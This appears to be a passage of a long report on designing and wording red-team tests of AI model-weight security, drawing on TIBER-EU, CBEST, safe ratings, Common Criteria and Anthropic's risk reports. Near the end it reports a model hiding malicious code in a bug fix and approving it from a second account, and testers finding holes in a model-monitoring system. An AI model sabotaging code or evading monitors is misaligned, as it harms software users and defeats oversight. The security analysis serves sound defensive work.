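| Implant | A device that the control team connects, or a powerful account like a supplier's | Detection of odd behaviour by trusted equipment; limits on moving data out | The cost of corrupting a supplier, whether inspection would find the implant, and how long it would last |
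| Close access | A locked laptop that the testers treat as stolen, or a device that an accomplice places | The laptop's own protection; detection and containment of an unknown device | Guards, locks and cameras, and the intruder's risk of arrest |
| Recruitment | A consenting employee's account, with the knowledge that goes with the job | Limits on what one employee can reach; detection of misuse; limits on moving data out | How many employees would agree, at what price, and how many would report the approach |

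The Norwegian guidance allows this substitute for a zero-day once the testers have tried several ways in without success. It assumes that a real attacker would eventually find or buy a suitable flaw. That is reasonable for a state but less so for a small criminal group, which may not be able to afford one. Once the testers are inside, the test does not reflect this difference.

A test of implants is limited mainly by how short it is. In the podcast episode *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team at RAND produced the 2024 report on weight security, said the SolarWinds malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its operators, who had roughly 14 months of undetected access. A 12-week test covers about a fifth of that period. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* adds that the attackers erased signs of their presence,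 which testers who are given an account have not had to do.

The cost of an implant is also hard to assign to one victim. The SolarWinds attackers put backdoors in 18,000 organisations and then chose more than 200 of them for closer attention. An AI developer might be one target among hundreds, and the attacker could spread the cost of corrupting the supplier across all of them.

Testers can carry out some close-access attacks directly, without a substitute. TIBER-EU lets testers try to enter a firm's premises if the firm formally consents and the testers stay within the law. A developer can therefore test its own locks and guards, and use substitutes only for places it doesn't control.

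When the forbidden step is recruiting an insider, the test starts after someone has agreed to help, so it doesn't measure how likely that is. Nevo describes a company where 50 people can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one wouldn't steal them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them would steal the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. If only five people had access, it would be about 90 percent. A test that starts from one employee's account would give the same result in both companies, although the first is much more exposed.

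### How much access to grant

Norges Bank recommends giving testers information before access, because information helps them less. A control team might first tell the testers which machine to look for, and only later give them an account on it. Under TIBER-EU, a firm should provide only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and without legal or ethical limits.

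The timing matters as much as the amount. The invented developer's eight testers spent six weeks failing to gain a foothold. If the plan had called for giving them an employee's account after two weeks without success, they would have had four weeks, or eight person-months, to attack the inner defences. The developer would have learned about both layers from one test, although with less evidence about the outer one.

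A substitute is too weak if it gives testers less than the forbidden step would have. A flaw in the developer's remote-access software might give an attacker control of the gateway that every employee uses, so a junior employee's account is a poor substitute for exploiting it. An account alone is also a poor substitute for a bribed engineer, who knows where the weights are and which alarms people ignore. CBEST addresses this by having the firm and the testers agree on both the account's privileges and the business information needed to simulate an insider.

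Testers can also be given too much access. TIBER-EU and Norges Bank's guidance rule out leg-ups that disable security controls or give direct access to flags, though Norges Bank makes an exception for intermediate flags. If the goal is to get a copy of the weights out of the company, read access to the weights is an intermediate flag, because the testers must still move the data out. The invented developer's second follow-up test would therefore fit the exception.

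The ban on disabling controls is harder to justify when the test simulates a state attacker, who might use a zero-day to disable one. An AI developer that isn't bound by TIBER-EU could run a separate trial with one control switched off, for example in an isolated copy of the system. The result would be evidence about the other controls only, and the developer should report it that way.

### Whether defenders should know

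The EU standard requires secrecy so that defenders are no more alert than usual. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) warns that a firm may not receive its attestation, the document confirming that the test took place, if it inappropriately tells the defenders about the test. Defenders who detect the testers will probably treat the intrusion as real. The control team lets them do so unless their response would harm the business or involve outsiders such as the police.

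Secrecy is essential for measuring how well defenders detect and respond to an attack. It matters much less for a hardware limit on outgoing data, which works the same way whoever is on duty. A developer with a small budget could tell the defenders about a test of the hardware limit and save its secret tests for controls that depend on people.

Under the EU standard, testers and defenders may also work together, with the authority's approval, when a test cannot otherwise continue. The standard calls this purple teaming. In the "catch-and-release" version, the testers try to continue, the defenders detect them, and the testers then resume. This time counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a reader can't tell from a test's length how much of it was secret.

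Help from the control team can reveal the test to the defenders. Norges Bank warns against creating accounts in the testers' real names, because an internet search may show that those people work in security. An account with unusual permissions can also arouse suspicion. Defenders who recognise it may make the attack harder by watching the account more closely, or easier by ignoring it as a harmless test account. A report that the defenders caught the testers should therefore explain what the defenders noticed. Norges Bank's *TIBER-NO Operational Guide* advises control teams to prepare accounts and machines as early as possible, so that they look credible by the time the testers need them.

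### Live systems or copies

Both CBEST and the EU standard require tests on live production systems, though CBEST makes exceptions for legal and ethical constraints. A live system has the forgotten accounts and badly installed controls that a clean copy may lack, but testing it can crash services or expose data. The EU standard requires testers to remove backdoors and malware afterwards and to securely delete any passwords they obtained.

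Testing the security of weights poses an extra problem, because a successful test would create another copy that someone could steal. CBEST lets testers stop once they are able to launch a destructive attack, but testers of weight security who stopped at the equivalent point would never attempt to transfer the weights.

A dummy file of the same size would let the testers attempt the transfer on the live network. The developer would need to store it under the same controls as the real weights and make sure its monitoring software treated both alike. Otherwise the testers might succeed only because the software classified the file as worthless, or fail because of a restriction that doesn't apply to the real weights.

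### Zero-days at later steps

Giving testers a foothold doesn't make up for the ban on zero-days if the ban still applies once they are inside the network. Nevo points out that attackers can use zero-days to get in, move between machines, defeat encryption or other protections around the weights, and avoid detection. Testers who start with an employee's account but may use only published flaws therefore simulate a state only at the first step, and a much weaker attacker after that.

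The developer can grant another leg-up wherever the stronger attacker would probably use another zero-day. For example, it could give the testers control of a server they can't break into and see whether they can move data out from there. But each leg-up skips a defence the test might have measured. If the developer grants enough of them, the test covers only a few controls that don't depend on secret flaws, such as a rule that two people must approve every transfer, and even the software running those controls may have flaws.

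AI developers have particular reason to plan for several leg-ups. Nevo considers machine-learning infrastructure less secure than other software, partly because companies are rushing to market and their training and monitoring tools depend on so much outside code. If that is right, a state probably wouldn't need to save its only zero-day for getting in.

### Recording the help

A report that doesn't mention the leg-ups testers received can mislead readers. If testers reach the weights after receiving an administrator's account, readers may think they broke in unaided. Readers may also think the outer defences stopped testers who failed after receiving an employee's account, even though those testers never had to get past them.

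The report should also give the reason for each leg-up. Under TIBER-EU, testers may receive one because they ran out of time or because the firm protected itself successfully. Only the second reason is evidence of good security. In Norges Bank's examples, each leg-up has a code, a reason, a condition for using it and a description of what it compensates for. The bank's *TIBER-NO Red Team Test Plan Guidance* also recommends a diagram of the planned attack that marks the leg-ups, which would show where testers might need help.

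Even under the EU standard, the attestation doesn't have to list leg-ups, though the testers' report and the summary for the authority must. The attestation's required contents include the dates of the test, the functions tested and the length of the active phase. A firm could therefore show a customer an accurate attestation that doesn't disclose how much help the testers received. An AI developer that publishes a one-page summary of a red-team test should list the leg-ups in it, since most readers will never see the full report.

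### The complaint that the test is unrealistic

When testers are given access and still fail, the result is usually stronger evidence of security than if they had needed to gain that access themselves. Critics object that handing over access skips a part of the attack that might have failed, and the officials in charge of American weapon programmes made a similar complaint to GAO. But skipping that part makes the testers' task easier than the one a real attacker would face. Suppose an attacker gains a foothold half the time and, from there, steals the weights one time in ten. The overall chance of theft by that route is 5 percent, and granting the foothold raises it to 10 percent.

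This reasoning works only if the testers' access is as good as what an attacker would gain from the forbidden step, and the testers match the attacker in other ways. It also applies to only one route at a time. If testers fail from an employee's account, that is little evidence of what an attacker who controls the hardware under the server could do.

The 2017 essay goes further and argues that testing the way in is pointless, because every organisation is vulnerable to phishing and learns nothing from a test that confirms it. That is too strong, since the essay itself mentions login systems that are less vulnerable to phishing, and a developer that uses one would want to know whether it works. Norges Bank's condition for one leg-up is a better guide. It lets an accomplice run the testers' program if employees don't fall for repeated phishing attempts, but not if a technical control blocked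 the program. That way, the firm can still count the control's success as a finding.

Giving testers initial access also leaves them more time to test the inside of the network, where testing is most needed. The foreword to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating insiders and supply-chain attackers because defences may be less concentrated inside the network than at its edge. DOT&E's findings at military commands suggest the same.

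The complaint is most convincing for implants. Alert defenders can notice a device that the control team plugs in on the first morning of a test, but traffic from an implant that arrived inside a new server would have been part of the network's normal traffic since engineers installed the server.

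## Wording a claim that names the attacker

Most people who rely on a red-team result will read only a few sentences from the developer, not the rules of engagement or the testers' full report. Those sentences have to make clear which attacker failed and which attackers the test left out. People who rate safes and security products have long written such sentences, stating how much resistance they found and against what kind of attack.

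### Ratings for safes and secure containers

UL, an American product-testing company, rates burglary-resistant safes by time and tools. A safe earns the TL-15 rating if it resists two skilled testers for 15 minutes while they use tools such as drills, grinding points and pressure devices. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, which is too small for most people's hands, according to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The TL-30 rating requires 30 minutes. The clock runs only while a tool is attacking the safe, so a real attack would take much longer than the rated 15 minutes, according to the retailer Dean Safe. The testers also see the engineering drawings and have about 20 minutes to plan, according to American Security's *UL Rated Safes*.

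A buyer who knows the rating code can also tell from a safe's rating what the testers left out. Under the UL (2009) safe standard, a TL-15 test covers only the door and front face, while a TL-15X6 test also covers the body. The TRTL classes add torches, and TXTL adds explosives.

The US government rates containers for classified material by the evidence a break-in would leave. The table lists the times and tools from the General Services Administration's *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001).

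| Kind of entry | Evidence left behind | Class 5 | Class 6 | Tools the testers may use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surreptitious | None that a user or a qualified inspector would find | 20 person-hours | 20 person-hours | Any, up to 150 pounds in total |
| Covert | Damage the intruder can hide from a user but not from an inspector | 30 person-minutes | 30 person-minutes | Commercial drills, a small propane torch and similar; no acetylene, burn bars or explosives |
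| Forced | Obvious damage | 10 person-minutes | No requirement | Unpowered tools only |

Up to two people may work at once, so ten person-minutes can pass in five minutes. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* lists documents as the typical contents of Class 6, and weapons and valuables as typical of Class 5. Class 6 presumably has no forced-entry requirement because an owner who knows that a secret document is gone can limit the damage. An AI developer benefits less from discovering a theft, since it can't recall the weights.

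A label inside the cabinet door gives the class, the times and the number of the specification. It doesn't list the tools, but anyone can look them up in the public specification. A developer's short claim could likewise refer to a longer public document that lists every limit of the test.

Old cabinet ratings also show why a claim should define its terms. Before October 1990, "surreptitious" entry included covert entry. A retired Class 3 cabinet is rated for 20 minutes against surreptitious entry, and its replacement, Class 6, is rated for 20 hours. The new cabinet isn't necessarily sixty times as strong, because "surreptitious" now covers fewer attacks. A developer that reports "no foothold" two years in a row could similarly mislead readers if it changed what counts as a foothold between reports.

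### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Safe ratings measure how long a safe withstands a fixed set of tools. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, combines five factors into one score called attack potential. Its evaluation manual (Common Criteria, 2022) assigns points as follows.

| Factor | Lowest score | Steps in between | Highest score |
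|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0: up to a day | 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months | 19: more than six months |
| Expertise | 0: layman | 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert | 8: experts in several distinct fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0: public | 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive | 11: critical, known to a few individuals |
| Window of opportunity | 0: unlimited access | 1 for easy, 4 for moderate | 10: difficult |
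| Equipment | 0: standard | 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke | 9: several bespoke types |

The manual then sorts successful attacks into bands. Certification has five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and a product fails at its chosen level if evaluators find a working attack that scores too low.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet |
|---|---|---|
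| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

If an attack worth 21 points breaks a product, for instance, the product can still claim level 4 but not level 5.

As an example, the manual scores an attack on a terminal that asks for a four- to six-digit number. In the worst case the user picks four different digits, which allows 5,040 combinations. The terminal rejects the 14 rising and falling sequences, such as 4321, leaving 5,026. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, and the lock-out rule allows 60 an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. It needs no skill, no inside knowledge and only standard equipment, and the manual gives it a total of 1 point. The manual's text calls that too low to rate, while its table puts it in the Basic band, but the terminal would fail at every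 level under either reading.

The manual has evaluators count what the attacker needs. They give no separate points for motivation because, according to the manual, it is hard to turn into a probability except in extreme cases. This fits Herley's complaint about claims that refer to "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

Evaluators must also report "residual vulnerabilities", weaknesses that only an attacker above the certified level could exploit. Gekker and colleagues want red teams to do much the same.

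### What carries over to a company's network

The scoring itself is a poor fit for a company. Suppose the invented developer uses the table to describe its red team, the eight outsiders who tried published flaws for six weeks and failed. The six weeks score 7 points and the testers' expertise scores 6, while public knowledge and standard tools score nothing. The window of opportunity could be "unlimited", because anybody can reach the company's login pages at any hour, or "difficult", because the testers needed access for more than a month with security staff on duty. The first reading gives a total of 13, which represents an Enhanced-Basic attacker, and the second gives 23, which represents a High one. The company's marketing department could therefore choose the higher rating for the same test.

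The score would also be unsuitable because Common Criteria scores successful attacks, which show what an attacker needs, while a failed attack shows only what wasn't enough on that occasion. The Common Criteria table ignores the number of people, so one expert working for six weeks would get the same points as eight experts working for the same time.

Changing the table would not remove some differences between products and companies. Evaluators can test a product to destruction because there are others like it. The General Services Administration receives two sample cabinets, drops them from 30 feet and attacks them with tools. A developer has only one network and needs it to work after the test. Manufacturers of approved cabinets also need written permission to change the design, and Common Criteria evaluators check that the version they test has the same reference as the version in the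 claim. A company that hires people, installs updates and opens accounts every day has no such reference.

Even within product testing, a rating scale designed for one kind of device may not suit another. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, notes that smartcards often can't receive updates, whereas connected devices often receive them regularly. It also describes attacks with several parts as "not really considered". Nearly all attacks on networks have several parts. Common Criteria warns that weaknesses which are hard to exploit separately may deserve a lower rating in combination, but leaves that to the evaluator's judgement.

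Developers can still set the terms beforehand, as other testers do. UL's testers know before they start drilling that a six-square-inch hole counts as success. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European method that defines the evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task in advance.

### The parts of a claim

A sound claim about a red-team test has ten parts. The form used to identify the tested attacker supplies most of the first six.

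| Part | What to state | A common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Asset and goal | What the testers tried to obtain, and what counted as success | "Our systems", which could mean the public website |
| Tested attacker | Who the testers were and which methods they could use | A label such as "advanced" |
| Effort | Person-months and calendar time | "Extensive testing" |
| Starting access | Accounts, documents and leg-ups | Leaving out the help |
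| Excluded vectors | Every barred method and off-limits target | "Within the agreed scope" |
| Result | The furthest point reached and what stopped the testers | "No critical findings" |
| Evidence for untested routes | Reviews, proofs or other tests, or the word "none" | Saying nothing |
| Confidence | A probability, the event it refers to and its basis | "Highly confident" |
| Date | When the test ran | Only the year of publication |
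| Expiry | A last date, and the events that end the claim sooner | No expiry at all |

The tested attacker may be quite different from the one a developer plans to resist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders. This commitment is a goal, so readers need a separate statement of which attackers have tried and failed.

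Confidence is the part most likely to confuse readers, because a claim can state one probability and warrant a different level of confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) give the example of a forecaster whose predictions of sun are right 19 times in 20, so a prediction of sun warrants 95 percent confidence. They explain that a developer can make a sweeping claim with little confidence or a modest claim with more. After a restricted test, the modest claim is nearly always the better choice, because a sweeping one would require confidence about attacks that nobody carried out.

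### Three wordings for the invented developer

Suppose the developer writes its claim soon after the six-week test, before paying for any follow-up tests. Its communications team offers this:

> Our model weights withstood a state-level red team.

This claim is too strong. The testers may have been playing a state, but the rules barred the methods that distinguish a state from a gang of competent criminals, so they couldn't carry out a "state-level" attack. "Withstood" implies that the testers attacked the defences around the weights, but they never got past the login pages. The sentence also omits the date, so the developer could keep repeating it for years.

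The lawyers object and propose a safer version:

> We protect our model weights with industry-leading security, which independent experts test regularly.

This sentence is probably true but empty, because it would be equally true if the experts had stolen the weights every time. It includes no attacker, result or date, so no later event could contradict it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one real developer's promise to make theft "extremely difficult" at 0 percent on one criterion because the promise contained no measurable threshold.

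An empty claim may also be of little use to a regulator. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models from theft. Under the accompanying Code of Practice, providers should set security goals based on foreseeable threats and keep testing their defences. The lawyers' sentence doesn't mention a threat, so an official can't compare it with such a goal.

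A sound version is much longer:

> From 14 September to 23 October 2026, eight experienced outside testers tried to copy our model weights over the internet. They started without accounts, passwords or internal documents and spent 12 person-months on the attempt. They could use published software flaws and phishing messages that we had approved. Two senior managers knew about the test, but our security staff did not. The testers never gained control of an account or machine on our network, and stopped when their time ran out. We barred zero-days (including unknown flaws in our own software), implants, close access and recruitment, as well as attacks on our suppliers, our cloud provider, our buildings, and employees' homes and personal accounts. We have no test evidence about these routes or about the defences inside our network, and we make no claim about attackers who can use the barred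 methods. We estimate an 87 percent chance that a second attempt of the same kind would fail. The estimate depends partly on assumptions that we wrote down before the test and have published. This claim ends on 23 April 2027, or earlier if one of the events listed in the full document occurs.

The first paragraph replaces "state-level" with facts readers can check against the rules and the testers' report. It also mentions that the testers ran out of time, so readers don't credit the defences with stopping them.

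The developer concedes the most in the second paragraph, which states that the test provides no evidence about the defences closest to the weights. Softening "no test evidence" to "limited evidence" would wrongly suggest that somebody had tested those defences a little. The words in brackets show that the ban on zero-days was the stricter kind.

The 87 percent comes from the three-state calculation, which gave a second attempt about a 13 percent chance of success. Publishing the assumptions lets a reader who rejects the developer's prior use the much weaker bound for a single failed attempt instead. The 87 percent refers to another attempt of the same kind, so a journalist who shortened it to "87 percent secure" would change the claim.

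The developer could fit the main points into one sentence for a web page: "In autumn 2026, eight outside testers using published flaws tried for six weeks to get into our network and failed; we did not test attacks by insiders, through suppliers or using unknown flaws." This sentence omits close access and the starting position, so it needs a link to the full version, but it still describes the attacker much better than either of the first two drafts.

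### Exclusions as open objections

A developer may need to support a broader claim, for instance when a government asks whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights. The developer can use an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the evidence to such a claim through intermediate claims. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for one way of building these cases, calls for a systematic search for objections, known as defeaters. A finished case includes a record of the answered objections.

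*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a gap between the evidence and the claim. An exclusion is normally an undercutting defeater, because nobody disputes that the testers failed, but their failure doesn't show that a state attacker would fail too.

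The developer can enter each exclusion as an objection to the claim "A state could not steal the weights".

| Exclusion | Open objection | Evidence that would narrow it | What could keep it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | An unknown flaw would get the attacker past the outer defences | Tests that start from each machine such a flaw could expose | More zero-days in the inner defences |
| Implants | Equipment or code from a supplier may already provide access | Design reviews and inspection of hardware | Implants that produce only normal-looking traffic |
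| Close access | An intruder could reach the machines that hold the weights | Physical tests of offices and, with the provider's consent, data centres | Burglars more skilled than the testers |
| Recruitment | An employee could copy the weights | Tests from a consenting employee's account in each role that can read them | Two recruits who approve each other's requests |

In the method Barrett and colleagues describe, a claim stays "unsupported" if investigators can neither refute nor confirm an objection to it. Every claim that depends on it then becomes unsupported too, up to the top-level claim. One unanswered row in the table is therefore enough to leave the claim about the state unsupported. The claim may still be true, but the developer isn't entitled to assert it.

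A developer can answer an objection by refuting it with evidence or by changing the system so that the objection no longer applies. For example, if the hardware never releases the weights to anyone, a recruited employee has nothing to copy. The developer can also narrow the claim, as the sound wording does. The possibility of recruitment doesn't undermine a claim about eight outsiders on the internet, but that claim leaves the government's question about the foreign service unanswered.

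The follow-up test in which testers started from an ordinary employee's account would partly answer two of the objections. It would apply to recruitment only for employees with that kind of account, and to zero-days only for flaws that would provide similar access. The developer should record these limits in the case and leave both objections open.

The developer can also accept an objection as a residual doubt, and may prefer to when in a hurry. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that somebody must accept every unresolved objection, or defeater, before the case is complete. Barrett and colleagues add that this requires explicitly assessing how likely and how severe the harm would be, and they define residual doubts as minor. By that standard, a developer can't simply accept the risk of recruitment, because RAND rates recruitment by a state as likely to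 work against a company with basic defences.

Counting resolved objections can give a misleading measure of progress. One method writes the count as *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number resolved and *y* the total. The four exclusions would give 0|4. If the developer then added twelve easy objections and answered them all, the count would be 12|16, although the four that matter would still be open. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for expressing confidence in these cases, instead gives each objection its own degree of credibility. This allows a doubt to be weak without being ruled out, which fits an armed break-in better than bribery.

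Probabilities are more informative than counts, but they fall quickly when a claim depends on several things being true. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case with seven components and found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each component. If the developer were 90 percent sure that each of the four excluded vectors would fail, and the four were independent, it could be about 66 percent sure (0.9^4) that all would fail. Without assuming independence, it could conclude only that the probability was at least 60 percent, which is 100 percent minus 10 for each vector.

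Such inputs are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of a language model play experts and estimate how likely various objections were to hold. The estimate for the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed was 69 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over ten runs. The small spread shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it isn't evidence that 69 percent is right, because every "expert" was a copy of the same model.

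People who build a case for their own product want it to succeed, so someone else should look for the objections. Barrett and colleagues compare the developer to a defence lawyer, who may argue one side because a prosecutor argues the other. They recommend challengers from inside the company and then from outside. They mention a missile defence system whose external review found a risk of accidental launch. For a weight-security claim, the outside challenger should receive the rules of engagement and be free to add objections the developer left out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists incompleteness and personal bias among the doubts a case must address.

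### When the claim ends

A secure container's approval can end in several ways. A container loses its approval if its label is missing, and if somebody has to force it open, a certified inspector must approve it again after repair. If government testers develop a new break-in method that the specification covers, the General Services Administration removes the model from its approved list until the manufacturer fixes it. The DoD Lock Program's schedule also retires filing cabinets from before 1989 in stages between October 2024 and October 2028, when some designs will be 60 years old.

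Removing a model from the list doesn't always affect containers already in use. In 2017 the manufacturer Fedsafes lost its place after repeated inconsistent test results, but its existing cabinets kept their approval. A developer should decide in advance what to do with its own claims if, say, a red team breaks in next year. It should then withdraw any claim that the network is still secure, but it can keep the statement that eight testers failed in autumn 2026.

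A company changes so often that "any significant change" would end its claim within days, or never, depending on who decided what was significant. Named events work better. The invented developer's full document could list these:

- The developer replaces its remote-access or login system, or moves the weights to another provider.
- A vendor announces a serious flaw in a product that the developer exposes to the internet, and the developer hasn't installed the fix within three days.
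- The developer discovers an intrusion, or learns that one of its suppliers has had one.
- New tools or techniques make an attack that the testers tried much cheaper or faster.

The last event has a precedent in Common Criteria. When evaluators assess a product built from parts that already have certificates, they don't normally re-examine weaknesses that were public during the original evaluation, but they must if new technology has made one significantly easier to exploit. AI tools that find or exploit flaws with little effort could mean that many claims need re-examining at once.

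Whether a discovery affects a claim depends on which step of the attack the testers tried. Better compression, as in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, would be a reason to re-examine a claim based on the follow-up test, in which testers tried to move a copy out. It would not affect the claim about the six-week test, which concerns getting in.

The claim needs a fixed end date as well as events that end it, because the developer may not notice those events or may be slow to admit them. Six months is a judgement, and a developer whose network changes quickly should choose a shorter period.

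### Publishing the exclusions

A list of exclusions could help an attacker choose a route. If the developer announces that nobody has tested its cloud provider, a thief may start there. This risk is real, but it depends greatly on how detailed the list is. An intelligence service gains almost nothing from reading that a test excluded recruitment, because nearly all tests do. It would gain much more from the name of an untested supplier, the volume of traffic that triggers an alarm, or a description of a weakness the developer hasn't fixed.

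The American container specification separates public from restricted details in roughly this way. Anyone can read that testers may not use explosives for covert entry, and that forced-entry testers have no power tools. The General Services Administration discloses "special techniques" only to qualified suppliers and federal staff who need to know. Manufacturers may not watch the break-in tests on their own cabinets, and when a cabinet fails, officials may explain the failure to them in a way that protects security.

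A developer could publish the categories of excluded attacks and put the details in a restricted annex for a regulator, a government customer or an insurer. If government testers contributed secret methods, the annex might have to be classified. Alternatively, the developer could publish the full report with the sensitive passages blacked out, which at least lets readers see how much is missing and from which chapters.

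Under both compromises, outside readers depend on someone else's judgement. They can't tell whether the developer withheld a passage because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. They also can't compare two developers whose annexes they can't read. A developer has a reason to publish the reassuring parts of an annex and keep the rest secret, so outsiders should treat as still open any objection answered only in the annex.

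Buyers of government-approved cabinets accept a similar arrangement, but they have a safeguard that customers of AI developers usually lack. The General Services Administration chooses the testing agency, even though the manufacturer pays for the tests. An AI developer normally chooses its own red team and decides what goes into the summary.

The developer can reduce what outsiders lose by naming a person or body that has read the whole annex and letting them publish their own opinion of whether the summary is fair. It can also state how many findings it has withheld and of what kind, and set a date for releasing each one after the repair. It can do all this without revealing how to break in. If even the categories of exclusion are too sensitive to publish, the developer can still say publicly that a test took place, but it shouldn't cite the failed attack as evidence of security to people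 who can't find out which attacks the testers were allowed to try.

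## Security claims that AI developers and their reviewers have made

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a claim about the security of its model weights and lists the attackers that the claim does not cover. Readers can therefore ask which attackers the claim does cover and what test evidence supports it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two tiers of safeguards. The stronger tier, ASL-3, is for models that could give meaningful help with the threats that worry the company most, such as making biological weapons. Safeguards in this tier aim to make the model weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft.

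Anthropic treats three groups of attackers as out of scope. The first is state programmes that specifically target the company, for instance by compromising an insider. The second is about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days. The third is sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

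Anthropic's claim mainly excludes certain attackers, whereas rules of engagement normally exclude methods, such as zero-days, regardless of who uses them. Whether the claim covers an attack therefore depends on who carries it out, as these examples show.

| Attack | Does the February claim cover it? |
|---|---|
| A criminal gang uses a published flaw | Yes |
| The gang buys a zero-day and uses that | Yes, unless the gang is one of the ten or so excluded groups |
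| The gang hacks the account of an engineer who can read the weights | Yes, because the engineer isn't helping |
| The gang bribes the same engineer | Apparently not, because the engineer is a sophisticated insider |
| The gang bribes a receptionist who has no route to the weights | Yes |
| A foreign intelligence service singles out Anthropic, by any method | No |

The third and fourth rows involve the same account and files, so an assumed-breach test starting from that engineer's account would provide evidence about both, even though Anthropic makes a claim about only one.

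"Most attackers" also refers only to the number of attackers, and Anthropic's exceptions include those with the most resources. A developer could be highly protected against 99 percent of the people who might try to steal its weights and still lose them to the first serious attempt by a state. Anthropic acknowledges that defending against such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

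The weakest part of the claim is its verb, since Anthropic says only that its safeguards "aim" to protect the weights. It also says it has "attempted" to align its programme with several established security standards. If an ordinary criminal gang stole the weights, that would show that Anthropic had missed its aim, but not that its claim was false.

### Controls without test results

The report's appendix on weight security lists ten controls as support but gives no test results. Some of the controls, such as limits on outgoing data, would hinder even the excluded attackers. A second employee must also approve each request for access to the weights, so a thief would need to recruit or deceive two people. Other controls mainly stop weaker attackers. For example, hardware login keys protect against fake login pages but not against a flaw in the software behind the real login page.

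A list like this is useful for deciding which tests to ask for. For example, Anthropic's systems are supposed to reject a stolen login token if the request comes from an unapproved network location. A developer could give testers such a token and have them try to use it from one, which would take days and endanger nobody. Without results of that kind, readers can judge a system only by the controls its developer describes, much as the officials GAO interviewed trusted their weapons because of the controls they had installed.

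The same report gives test results for some of Anthropic's defences. One of its language models checks the coding work of others for signs of sabotage. In trials, the checker caught 91 percent of 187 simulated attacks, all 37 in a simple set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98 percent of 46 in another set. Anthropic also admits that when staff review commands before a model runs them, the review appears weak against even simple disguises. Anthropic could publish similar results for weight security, giving the number of testers, the control they attacked, the time they had and how often it stopped them.

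Anthropic redacted other security information for reasons of public safety, namely part of a footnote about the second-employee rule and one whole appendix. Redacting details that would help a thief is reasonable, but knowing how many person-months testers spent on an attack would hardly help one.

### Changes by autumn 2026

A second risk report, covering February to July, followed in August 2026. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes its account of weight security as nearly the same as the first report's. Anthropic again said its protections were meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. It added that no frontier AI developer, including Anthropic, currently stops those attackers.

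This concession is more informative than many positive claims would be. It covers what a government would want to know, and readers can believe it without a red-team report because the company has no obvious reason to understate its own security.

Anthropic also expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. New computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies, and motivated attackers are improving faster than defences. As the company closes other ways of copying a model's abilities, such as training an imitation on its answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Because of these trends, a security claim should be treated as valid for only a short time.

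The same ten controls appear in August, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The company did at least disclose how many caveats it is withholding. Still, any particular control a reader wants to rely on has a six in ten chance of having an undisclosed weakness or limit.

The August report does describe a red-team exercise. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own models and found several new vulnerabilities. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic judged none of them as severe as the ones it already knew about. This is evidence from a real test, but it concerns whether the company would notice a misbehaving AI model, which is only loosely connected to whether a thief could steal the model's weights.

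In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors didn't reach any weights. But they showed that people at a supplier could get something valuable with modest means. The fast response is encouraging, but the two weeks before it matter more for theft, because a thief has to act before anyone notices.

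Anthropic's February figure of about ten non-state groups is the part of the claim most likely to go out of date, because it depends on how many groups can develop zero-day attacks, and AI models may be raising that number. According to the August commentary, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times in July with safeguards removed, and in ten runs models took action on the live internet against real targets. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change. The attempt involved no zero-day and hit the wrong target, but attacks through the software supply chain used to require a patient and skilled team.

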